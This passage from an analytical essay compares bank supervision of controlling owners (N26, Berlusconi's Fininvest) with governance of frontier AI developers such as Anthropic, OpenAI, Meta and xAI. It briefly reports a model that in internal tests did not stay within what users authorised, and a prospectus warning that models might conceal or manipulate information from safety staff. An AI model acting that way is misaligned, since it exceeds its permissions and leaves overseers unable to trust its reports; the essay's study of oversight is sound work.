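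BaFin's criticism gave other shareholders a reason to push for the founders' departure, though its public orders did not remove them. Bloomberg Law's *N26 Co-CEO Stalf to Leave Role After Investors Push for Change* (2025) reports that some investors urged both founders to step down after a critical BaFin report. PYMNTS's *N26 Faces Leadership Overhaul Amid Regulator Pressure* describes a proposed deal in which the founders would leave their posts and give up their special votes, and some investors would accept lower returns.

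The investors had other motives. According to Sikder, the terms of the 2021 funding round guaranteed them a return of 25% a year, and the founders' vetoes would have hindered any sale or restructuring. The supervisor's pressure may have strengthened the investors' position in a dispute that was partly about money.

Under the original plan, which N26 (2025) announced in August, the founder Stalf would have joined the bank's supervisory board after a transition period. N26 (2025) says that the founders and investors together proposed Andreas Dombret, a former member of the German central bank's executive board, as the next chairman.

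Shareholders elected Dombret and two others to the supervisory board in November, subject to BaFin's approval (N26, 2025). They added two more members the following June, according to Teleborsa's *N26 nomina due esperti di tecnologia e banking nel Supervisory Board* (2026). Neither founder was among the five. In November 2026, dpa-AFX's *N26 will Kundenzahl bis 2030 mindestens verdoppeln* (2026) reported that both founders had to leave in an investor revolt but still owned shares.

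The bank survived the restrictions. Its revenue in 2025 was 11% below plan, partly because it had less to spend on marketing than intended, but it made a profit of €1.6 million after a loss of €42 million the year before. dpa-AFX reports that BaFin had limited the bank's marketing budget. Dargan would not say a year later whether that limit still applied, because exchanges with the supervisor are confidential.

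N26's investors could push the founders out because they had money at stake and enough votes or contractual rights to bargain with. A growth cap would have worked differently at PrivatBank. Its two owners together held roughly 90% of the bank, so they would have borne most of the cost, but nobody else could have replaced them.

BaFin also has a stronger tool that it did not use at N26. In June 2026 it suspended the powers of all three managers of Berenberg, a private bank in Hamburg, and appointed two special representatives to replace them. Deutschlandfunk's *BaFin entmachtet Berenberg-Bank-Leitung wegen möglicher Verstöße* (2026) calls this the most severe personnel measure available to BaFin. The bank said BaFin acted because of signs of possible governance breaches connected with unexplained transactions. Such a measure can take effect faster than an investor revolt, but the owners keep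 their shares.

### Silvio Berlusconi and Banca Mediolanum

Silvio Berlusconi, the former Italian prime minister, owned 61.21% of Fininvest, a holding company that had held about 30% of the Mediolanum banking group since 1996. By the method described earlier, his cash-flow rights in the group were about 18% (0.6121 × 0.3016). Fininvest controlled the group jointly with another shareholder, so no single owner chose the whole board.

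In August 2013 Berlusconi's conviction for tax fraud became final. The Bank of Italy decided in October 2014 that he no longer met the reputation test for owners of large stakes. It ordered Fininvest to sell the part of its stake above 9.99% within 30 months of setting up a trust to handle the sale, and suspended the voting rights on those shares until then.

Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, suspended the order in December 2015 and annulled it in March 2016. Meanwhile the holding company, Mediolanum, had merged into its subsidiary, Banca Mediolanum, so Fininvest now held the bank's shares directly.

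By then, the European Central Bank (ECB) had the final say on large stakes in euro-area banks. It and the Bank of Italy instead argued that the merger and the court's decision together meant Fininvest and Berlusconi had acquired a new stake, which needed approval. In October 2016 the ECB opposed the acquisition because of Berlusconi's reputation. The EU's General Court upheld its decision in 2022.

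In September 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that judgment and annulled the ECB's decision. It gave three main reasons:

- An order to sell shares is not a sale. Fininvest had kept its 30% throughout and lost only the use of some votes, so it could not have acquired the stake again in 2016.
- A change from indirect to direct ownership is not an acquisition if the size of the holding stays the same. The rules depend on how much influence an owner has and make no distinction between direct and indirect stakes.
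- The approval rules apply only to acquisitions made after member states had to adopt them, at the end of 2013. Fininvest had bought its shares 17 years earlier.

The judges found no support in the legislation for treating a change in legal structure as a purchase, although the European Commission had made a reasonable argument for the ECB. The Commission said owners could rearrange an existing stake without a new review only if a supervisor had assessed them at least once, and nobody had ever assessed Fininvest's holding in the bank.

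The Court decided the case without examining most of the appeal, including the complaints about procedure, and did not find that Berlusconi was a suitable owner. The ECB can therefore still reject unsuitable buyers, including on grounds of reputation, but it cannot treat an existing owner as a buyer just because evidence against that owner has come to light.

A separate provision of the same directive requires that national supervisors be able to act against any large shareholder whose influence is likely to harm a bank's sound management. For example, they can suspend the shareholder's votes. But a conviction for tax fraud at another company does not in itself show that an owner is harming the bank, and proving harmful influence is harder than rejecting an applicant with a poor reputation.

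Almost ten years passed between the Bank of Italy's order and the final ruling. Berlusconi died in 2023, and his children continued the case. EU law can keep an unsuitable buyer out of a bank, but a supervisor can be much less sure of using it to remove an owner whose stake predates the rules.

### Comparing banks before and after

These cases do not show how much risk each measure prevented, because nobody knows how the banks would have fared without it. Yes Bank failed after its founder, Kapoor, left, but the Reserve Bank had removed him because the bank was already in trouble. N26 made its first profit in the year its founders left, but its revenue had been growing before then.

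*The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2021) provides better evidence about supervision in general, using the partly random selection of Italian banks for inspection. Inspected banks reclassified more loans as bad, cut credit to weak companies and later shifted new lending towards more productive ones. Supervisors can therefore uncover losses that a bank has hidden and change how it lends. But the study measured the effects of inspecting banks, not of removing owners or restricting their votes.

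India's term limit would make a useful test. In 2021 some founders had already served 12 years and others had not, mainly because their banks had opened at different times. Researchers could compare lending to the founder's associates at the two groups of banks before and after each departure, though the results might be uncertain because few Indian banks have founder chief executives. Ownership caps would be harder to study because owners can sell shares to friends who vote as they are told.

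### The case for and against ownership caps

A cap on voting shares prevents one person from choosing the directors by votes alone, before any harm occurs. It also means the risk function has only managers to restrain, as at most large American banks, where Ellul and Yerramilli linked a strong chief risk officer to lower risk. Canada limits any one holder to 20% of the voting shares of its largest banks, which helps explain why nearly all the Canadian banks in Caprio and colleagues' data were widely held.

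Opponents reply that a bank without a large owner may have nobody with enough at stake to watch its managers. Caprio and colleagues found that banks were worth more when their controlling owner had larger cash-flow rights, which suggests investors see some benefit in such an owner. But investors may partly be valuing the extra risk that Laeven and Levine found at such banks.

A cap on a founder's stake can make diversion more attractive if the founder still runs the bank. Suppose a founder holds 30% of a bank's shares, and the bank lends 10 to the founder's own company, which never repays. By the formula from the theory section, the founder gains 7. If a cap cuts the stake to 15% and the founder stays in charge, the gain rises to 8.5. Kapoor, whose family held less than 11% of his bank, had less to lose from its failure than a founder with half the shares.

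Limiting an owner's votes avoids this problem because the owner remains exposed to losses. Kotak's settlement worked this way, as did the Bank of Italy's order while Fininvest waited to sell. Votes matter less when the founder is also chief executive, so a vote limit works best with a limit on how long the chief executive can serve.

Owners can also hide their shares, as Truong My Lan did at Saigon Commercial Bank despite Vietnam's cap on individual stakes. A cap therefore needs a supervisor who can trace ownership and suspend the votes of anyone who conceals it.

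### Captured, misled or overruled

Tools that bypass the board put more responsibility on the supervisor. Its staff may take bribes, as at Saigon Commercial Bank, or it may be misled, as at PrivatBank, or act slowly, as with Banco Master. Giving such a supervisor more power could give owners more reason to bribe its staff. The supervisor could also use that power against owners who had offended the government.

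Rules that take effect on a fixed date, such as term limits for chief executives, leave less to an official's judgment. An inspector who takes a bribe can delay a finding about bad loans, but cannot easily hide that a founder has been chief executive for 12 years. Having a second authority review the first one's decisions also helps, as the ECB does for large stakes in euro area banks. But a term limit does not constrain a founder in the early years, when a bank may grow fastest, and a second authority may rely on the same false accounts as the first.

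Supervisors who act on early suspicions will sometimes remove a competent founder and frighten depositors, but if they wait for proof, the money may already be gone. Temporary measures do less harm if the supervisor is wrong. BaFin could relax N26's growth cap in stages, whereas a forced sale of shares is difficult to reverse. But an owner can wait for a temporary measure to end, and N26's problems returned within a year after BaFin removed the cap.

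Owners can also appeal to the courts, as Fininvest did successfully. Judicial review protects them from arbitrary decisions, which matters especially where the government owns competing banks or wants control of private ones. The ECB lost the Fininvest case because it applied a rule about share purchases to someone who had bought his shares long before, so the case doesn't show that judges generally refuse to act against owners.

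Legislators could fix that by requiring large shareholders to pass the suitability test again every few years, no matter when they bought their shares. Existing owners would no doubt challenge the law as interference with their property. A court might accept it more readily if owners who failed the test lost their votes but could keep their shares or choose when to sell them.

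## What the bank evidence implies for frontier AI developers

A bank supervisor can reject an unsuitable buyer or block a founder's reappointment as chief executive. No American authority has these powers over the owner of an AI developer, because these companies need no licence to train or release a model. Restraint on their owners has to come mostly from inside the company, or from rules that are newer and looser than those for banks.

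### Who controls each developer

Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls more than 61% of its votes, according to a shareholder resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. RankRed's *Who Owns Meta in 2026?* (2026), a weaker source than a company filing, estimates that he owns only about 13% of the equity. The difference comes from a class of shares with ten votes each. A proposal aimed at this structure won 26.5% of the vote at the 2026 annual meeting, according to the newsletter corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two thirds of the other votes were in favour.

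Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold 52% of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, but own less than 11% of it, according to PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* lists both as candidates for re-election to the board, alongside Sundar Pichai, the hired chief executive. The ballot also included a shareholder proposal on the board's oversight of AI (Boardroom Alpha, 2026). That proposal and every other shareholder proposal that year failed.

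Elon Musk's xAI, which makes the Grok models, is now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Before SpaceX listed on Nasdaq in June 2026, Musk held 85.1% of its votes, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). InvestingLive (2026) reports that he had 12.3% of the Class A shares and 93.6% of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Those percentages imply that he owned about half of the company. Fortune (2026) describes a letter from investors who expected him to have 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, he elects a majority of the board through his Class B shares. Only Class B holders can remove him as chief executive, so his removal would require his own votes.

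Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides control between its seven co-founders and a trust. Under the structure in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company that the founders own together holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that the founders decide by majority how to cast those votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, holds another share that elects four of the seven directors. Neither share carries a right to profits.

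The founders' economic stake comes from their ordinary shares, of which they have about 1.70 billion between them by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The company listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. That price valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), so there were about 13.3 billion of them:

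founders' cash-flow rights = 1.70 ÷ 13.3 = 0.13, or 13%

The true figure is probably a little lower, because the founders' holdings include some options. It falls to about 9% after counting all the shares that employees and others could still receive.

OpenAI has no founder with a controlling stake. When it restructured in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a charity, kept the power to appoint and remove the operating company's directors. The foundation held about 26% of the equity and Microsoft about 27%. Later share sales will have changed those percentages, but the foundation's power over the board does not depend on them. The two boards had almost the same members at the time, including Sam Altman, the chief executive.

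DeepSeek, a privately held Chinese developer, publishes much less about its ownership. According to Chinese company records from May 2024, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, owned about 84% of the company.

| Developer | Controlling owner | Control rights | Cash-flow rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Over 61% | About 13% |
| Google | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52% | Under 11% |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Elon Musk | 79–85% | 42–50% |
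| Anthropic | Seven founders and a trust | Founders 50.1% on most matters; trust elects four of seven directors | Founders about 13%, trust none |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Appoints the whole board | About 26% in 2025 |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | About 84% in 2024 | Not disclosed in detail |

At the four founder-controlled companies with published figures, the founders' excess control rights are between about 35 and 48 percentage points, compared with 25 for the family in the first pyramid example.

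### Founders, trusts and private investors

The bank studies apply to some of these owners better than to others. Laeven and Levine found more risk at banks whose owners had larger cash-flow rights. This finding is most relevant to Musk and Liang, who own much of their companies, and less relevant to Zuckerberg and Page. Few of those banks had an active founder, so the study is weak evidence about any of them. Saghi-Zedek and Tarazi's finding on excess control rights fits Zuckerberg and Page better, but it probably reflects diversion at least in part, and diversion is not the main danger at an AI developer.

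The Spanish savings banks, which had no shareholders, are the closest banking comparison to OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust. Their board members could not profit from taking risks, but they also had none of their own money at stake. At both the Spanish and the German banks, leaders with finance experience were associated with fewer bad loans or smaller losses.

If that pattern carries over, trustees and the directors they choose need to understand AI as well as be independent. Anthropic wants trustees with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust's chair, Neil Shah, has a background in global health. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi considers the trust a good body for corporate governance but not an AI safety body.

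Private ownership is a separate matter because it mainly affects what outsiders can learn. Before Anthropic's prospectus, the public could read its certificate of incorporation but not its agreements with investors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. The prospectus disclosed each founder's holding and the members of board committees. Outsiders cannot check these details at DeepSeek. But a stock market listing does not give other shareholders much power, as the vote at Meta shows.

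### Anthropic's trust and safety committee

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) lists its members in October 2026 as Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust had elected both to the board, so neither got his seat through the founders' votes.

Anthropic's use of trustees to choose directors goes further than Bebchuk and Hamdani's proposal for directors accountable to outside shareholders. Unlike those shareholders, the trustees gain nothing from a higher share price, so they have less reason to choose directors who favour a profitable gamble. None of the banks in the earlier sections combined a comparable arrangement with a founder who held most of the ordinary votes.

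The founders still have considerable influence over the trust's majority on the board. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, a machine-edited version of a news story, the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove one of its four directors, and the founders will probably control that committee. Its members include Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors on nominating committees but exempts "controlled companies", in which one holder or group can elect the board. On this reading, the trust can fill three seats alone, the founders can fill three, and the two sides must agree on the seventh.

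The trust's position on the board was weaker just before the listing. One of its four seats was vacant in October 2026, according to loops, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the trust's three directors had opposed the other three, he would have decided the vote.

thezvi reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if employees, who have special shares for certain votes, side with them. Employees' voting power depends largely on how many of their ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, so it would have to persuade or replace directors.

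Anthropic's responsible scaling officer is the executive most like a CRO, and oversees the policy that links the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models. Sam McCandlish held the post first, and Jared Kaplan, who was also chief science officer, took over in 2024. Both are co-founders, and each has one of the seven votes in the founders' company. A bank that followed the Basel principles would not give the CRO's job to a major shareholder who also ran part of the business.

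A founder who serves as responsible scaling officer has more power than an ordinary risk officer. Under the versions of the responsible scaling policy that Anthropic adopted in 2024 and 2025, that officer and the chief executive together approved model releases. A founder with billions of dollars in shares does not depend on a salary, and the chief executive cannot cancel his vote. José Maria Ricciardi had similar protection at Banco Espírito Santo, and he was the insider who openly opposed Salgado. But the arrangement is a check only if one founder is willing to oppose the other six.

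Of the four powers, Anthropic's committee looks strongest on staying in post, because the trust elects its members. Its power to refuse is weaker, because two directors out of seven cannot stop a release by their own votes unless the board has delegated that decision to them. They can take a complaint outside the board to the trust, but the trust is part of the company's own structure and has no power to inspect or sanction the company.

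### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, who then controlled the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, because they had lost confidence in him. Microsoft, other investors and most of the staff pressed for his return. He was back within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts.

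This was almost the reverse of the usual case at a controlled bank. Altman had no votes that could remove the directors. They had full legal authority to remove him, but could not stay in post after using it. Employees held equity whose value depended on the company's future, and investors could offer Altman and the staff jobs elsewhere. The episode suggests that an AI executive may not need votes to defeat an overseer if the company cannot function without the people who follow that executive.

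This does not show that OpenAI's directors were right to dismiss Altman. They explained their decision poorly, and staff may have supported him for reasons other than money. Still, N26's investors used their bargaining power on the same side as the supervisor, while OpenAI's investors used theirs against the directors.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee now belongs to the foundation. Its chair, Zico Kolter, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Under the 2025 restructuring, he sat on the foundation's board and could observe the operating company's board meetings, but he was not a member of that board. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the restructuring. OpenAI agreed that the committee could require safety measures for a model, including halting its release.

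The committee thus has a clearer power to refuse than any risk committee under the Basel principles. It may also be able to turn to the attorneys general, who can enforce the commitments OpenAI made to them. But the foundation's board decides whether the committee's members keep their posts. If most of that board's members also direct the company, they would be judging a refusal that blocked their own plans.

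Staff below the committee level depend more on the job market for protection when they object. Jan Leike, who helped lead safety work at OpenAI, left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic soon afterwards. Employees at PrivatBank had no comparable employer nearby. A safety researcher who can find similar work within weeks has less to fear from objecting, although the company loses the person who objected when they leave.

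The other founder-controlled companies offer less to compare. In 2025 Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance, as part of a settlement with shareholders who had sued over its antitrust problems. Page and Brin still have enough votes to decide who can serve on it. SpaceX, like Anthropic, qualifies as a controlled company, so it can operate without some of the independent committees that Nasdaq requires of other listed companies.

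### A European code with a banker's vocabulary

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, borrows from bank regulation. Its safety and security chapter uses EU banking law's term "management body in its supervisory function". The chapter divides responsibility for severe risks among those who oversee, those who manage, those who monitor and those who provide assurance, as an internal auditor does.

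A company can satisfy these provisions by giving oversight to a board committee, such as a risk committee, or to another suitable independent body. It should give the monitoring role to a senior executive, and the code suggests the title chief risk officer. That executive must not also be responsible for the research or product development that creates the risk. A chief science officer who leads research would therefore be a poor choice, but the company's responsible scaling officer does not have to be the one who holds the monitoring role.

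The chapter also describes a healthy risk culture, in which staff can raise concerns and the company does not retaliate against those who report them to the authorities. Such a culture supports the third and fourth powers. But none of the responsibility provisions sets a test for independence from a shareholder. A founder's nominees could fill the whole committee, and a close friend of the founder could be the monitoring executive if they did not run research or products.

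OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act still applies to Meta, and companies that do not follow the code must show in another way that they meet their obligations. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could begin to fine developers of general-purpose models for poor risk management in August 2026. It has no power to decide whether Zuckerberg or Musk is fit to own an AI developer.

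### The White House accord and Illinois SB 315

In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, companies promise four layers of oversight: internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an "independent committee of the board of directors" that receives reports from the others, according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Banks have a similar sequence of business controls, risk staff, auditors and a board committee.

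Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Pichai, Dario Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended but did not sign. Zuckerberg and Musk committed companies they control, and Amodei a company he controls with others, to oversight by directors they may help choose. The accord is not legally enforceable, though its text leaves open the possibility of turning its measures into law.

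The accord does not define "independent", the most important word here. Under a stock exchange's definition, a longtime friend of the founder could qualify. At Meta or SpaceX, the founder could also use his votes to remove any committee member who asked unwelcome questions.

The auditor also depends on the company it audits. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord provides for neither a government-appointed auditor nor a common method of testing. A company can choose its evaluator, agree on the questions and decline to renew the contract. PrivatBank's owners had similar control over who audited the bank.

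Illinois's SB 315 addresses outside audits of frontier developers. Such an audit can help establish whether a company follows its own safety procedures. It would restrain the owner as well as the managers only if the auditor did not depend on the owner for the next contract and someone had the power to act on the findings. An audit that went only to a board the owner controls would have the same result as the central bank's audit of PrivatBank.

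### Two releases held back in 2026

OpenAI and Meta each held back a model in 2026 on safety grounds. Reuters reported on 28 September, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. Two weeks earlier, according to the Indian news outlet ETV Bharat, Zuckerberg had said that Meta delayed one of its Muse models because of safety and security concerns.

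Both decisions had a commercial cost, so they are evidence that these companies will sometimes delay a product. The OpenAI case also suggests that internal tests can influence a release, whereas a risk report at Banco de Brasília had no such influence. But in neither case did an overseer overrule an owner. Zuckerberg is Meta's controlling owner, and his account leaves open that he may have agreed with the delay or ordered it himself.

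The reports about OpenAI describe a decision by the company, not a veto by the Safety and Security Committee. Even a veto would show only the owner restraining managers, because the committee belongs to the foundation, which is OpenAI's controlling owner. That restraint could be valuable to the public, but risk committees at banks already restrain managers where the owner wants caution.

Anthropic could provide a more informative test, because its trust and its founders can disagree. If directors elected by the trust stopped a release that most of the founders wanted and were still on the board a year later, that would come close to the case missing from the bank record. No such case is publicly known.

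### Harm to people outside the company

The main danger at a controlled bank is often that the owner will take its money. This can happen at AI developers too, especially where one person controls several companies. Musk's xAI merged with the former Twitter and then with SpaceX, and he was on both sides of each deal. Other shareholders had reason to ask whether the prices were fair, and the rules on conflicted transactions address the risk of unfair pricing.

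But the risks that set frontier AI apart fall mostly on people who own no shares in the developer. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. Criminals might use a model to attack computer systems, or the model might do serious damage while pursuing a task. These harms are more like the deposit insurer's losses in the first theoretical example than like a loan to the owner's company.

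Suppose a developer is worth 1,000, and an early release would add 20 to its value but carry a 1% chance of causing an accident that does 10,000 of damage to outsiders. The company can pay no more than the 1,000 it is worth.

| | Gain from release | Expected cost of accident | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders together | 20 | 10 | +10 |
| Founder with 13% of the shares | 2.6 | 1.3 | +1.3 |
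| Everyone, including outsiders | 20 | 100 | −80 |

The founder gains whether the stake is 13% or 100%. In the diversion example, a larger stake could deter the owner. Here the gain and the loss both grow with the stake, so its size doesn't change the owner's decision. Excess control rights, which are central to the bank studies, are therefore a poor guide to how willing an owner is to put outsiders at risk.

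Directors who answer to the other shareholders would not block the release either, because those shareholders expect to gain 8.7 from it. A trustee with no shares who cares equally about everyone would refuse it. This is the best argument for a body like Anthropic's trust, provided its trustees care about outsiders and can enforce their decision.

The example considers only financial motives. A founder would also suffer in a catastrophe that affected everyone, and may sincerely want to prevent one. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what each could gain from a gamble. When the company listed, Amodei pledged to take as long as necessary over training and release, and not to bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He may well mean it, but an owner's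 promise to be cautious is reliable only while the owner remains cautious, and a risk function matters most when the owner changes his mind.

The prospect of future profits can make a bank's owner cautious, but competition could change this for AI developers. A developer may lose its future profits by waiting, which can push its owner to release earlier. thezvi interprets Anthropic's prospectus to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI systems help to build better ones, and that it won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

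### Licences, capital and inspectors

Bank regulation addresses harm to outsiders partly by making shareholders put up money. If the developer in the example had to hold insurance or capital for the full 10,000 of damage, its expected cost would rise from 10 to 100 and its owner would prefer to wait. No general rule requires AI developers to do this. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic had $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 but had also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. Victims of a large accident might have to compete with Anthropic's suppliers for payment.

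Supervision of AI models is also much lighter than supervision of banks. Large American banks have on-site examiners who can ask for any record. In a June 2026 executive order, President Trump asked AI developers for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). The review framework is voluntary, and in September a coalition of advocacy groups was still asking the White House to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A risk officer at an AI developer who reports a danger to the government may therefore reach officials who cannot order the company to do anything.

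Bank failures should make reformers modest about what stronger supervision would achieve. PrivatBank, Banco Master and Saigon Commercial Bank were all licensed, inspected and subject to capital rules. If their owners could defeat or outlast those checks, AI developers' committees, which have fewer powers behind them, are unlikely to do better against an equally determined owner. The committees might still work well with owners who want advice.

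In some respects, though, an AI developer's owner may be easier to restrain than a bank's. Thousands of outside researchers can test a model once it is sold to the public, whereas a bank can hide a bad loan for years. Skilled staff are scarce, so an owner who ignores them may lose them to a rival. Developers also need enormous sums from investors and computing suppliers, any of whom could demand better safeguards before providing more. At Anthropic, however, Amazon and Google hold mostly or partly non-voting shares, and OpenAI's experience in 2023 shows that investors may use their influence to protect the company's value.

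Public testing does not cover models that a developer uses only internally. Risk staff may also receive information that is unreliable in a way that has no equivalent in banking. PrivatBank's risk reports could be false because people falsified them, but Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced models might themselves "conceal or manipulate information". An honest owner and a capable safety team could then both believe a dangerous model was safe.

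Placing outside evaluators inside the companies could reduce some of these problems. Dario Amodei proposed this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Anthropic committed to hosting them without waiting for its rivals. The news agency ANI reported that Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works alongside the staff should notice more than one who is given a finished model for a month, and may hear about disagreements that never reach the board.

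These evaluators would resemble the resident examiners at large banks, but they would be there at the company's invitation. Their main power would be to learn what happens inside the company, and they could not stop a release. Their contracts would determine whether they could warn the public or a government, and a company that disliked their findings could end the arrangement unless it had given up that right. A law could protect their access and let them report to a public authority without the company's permission, but that authority would still need its own powers to act against the owner.
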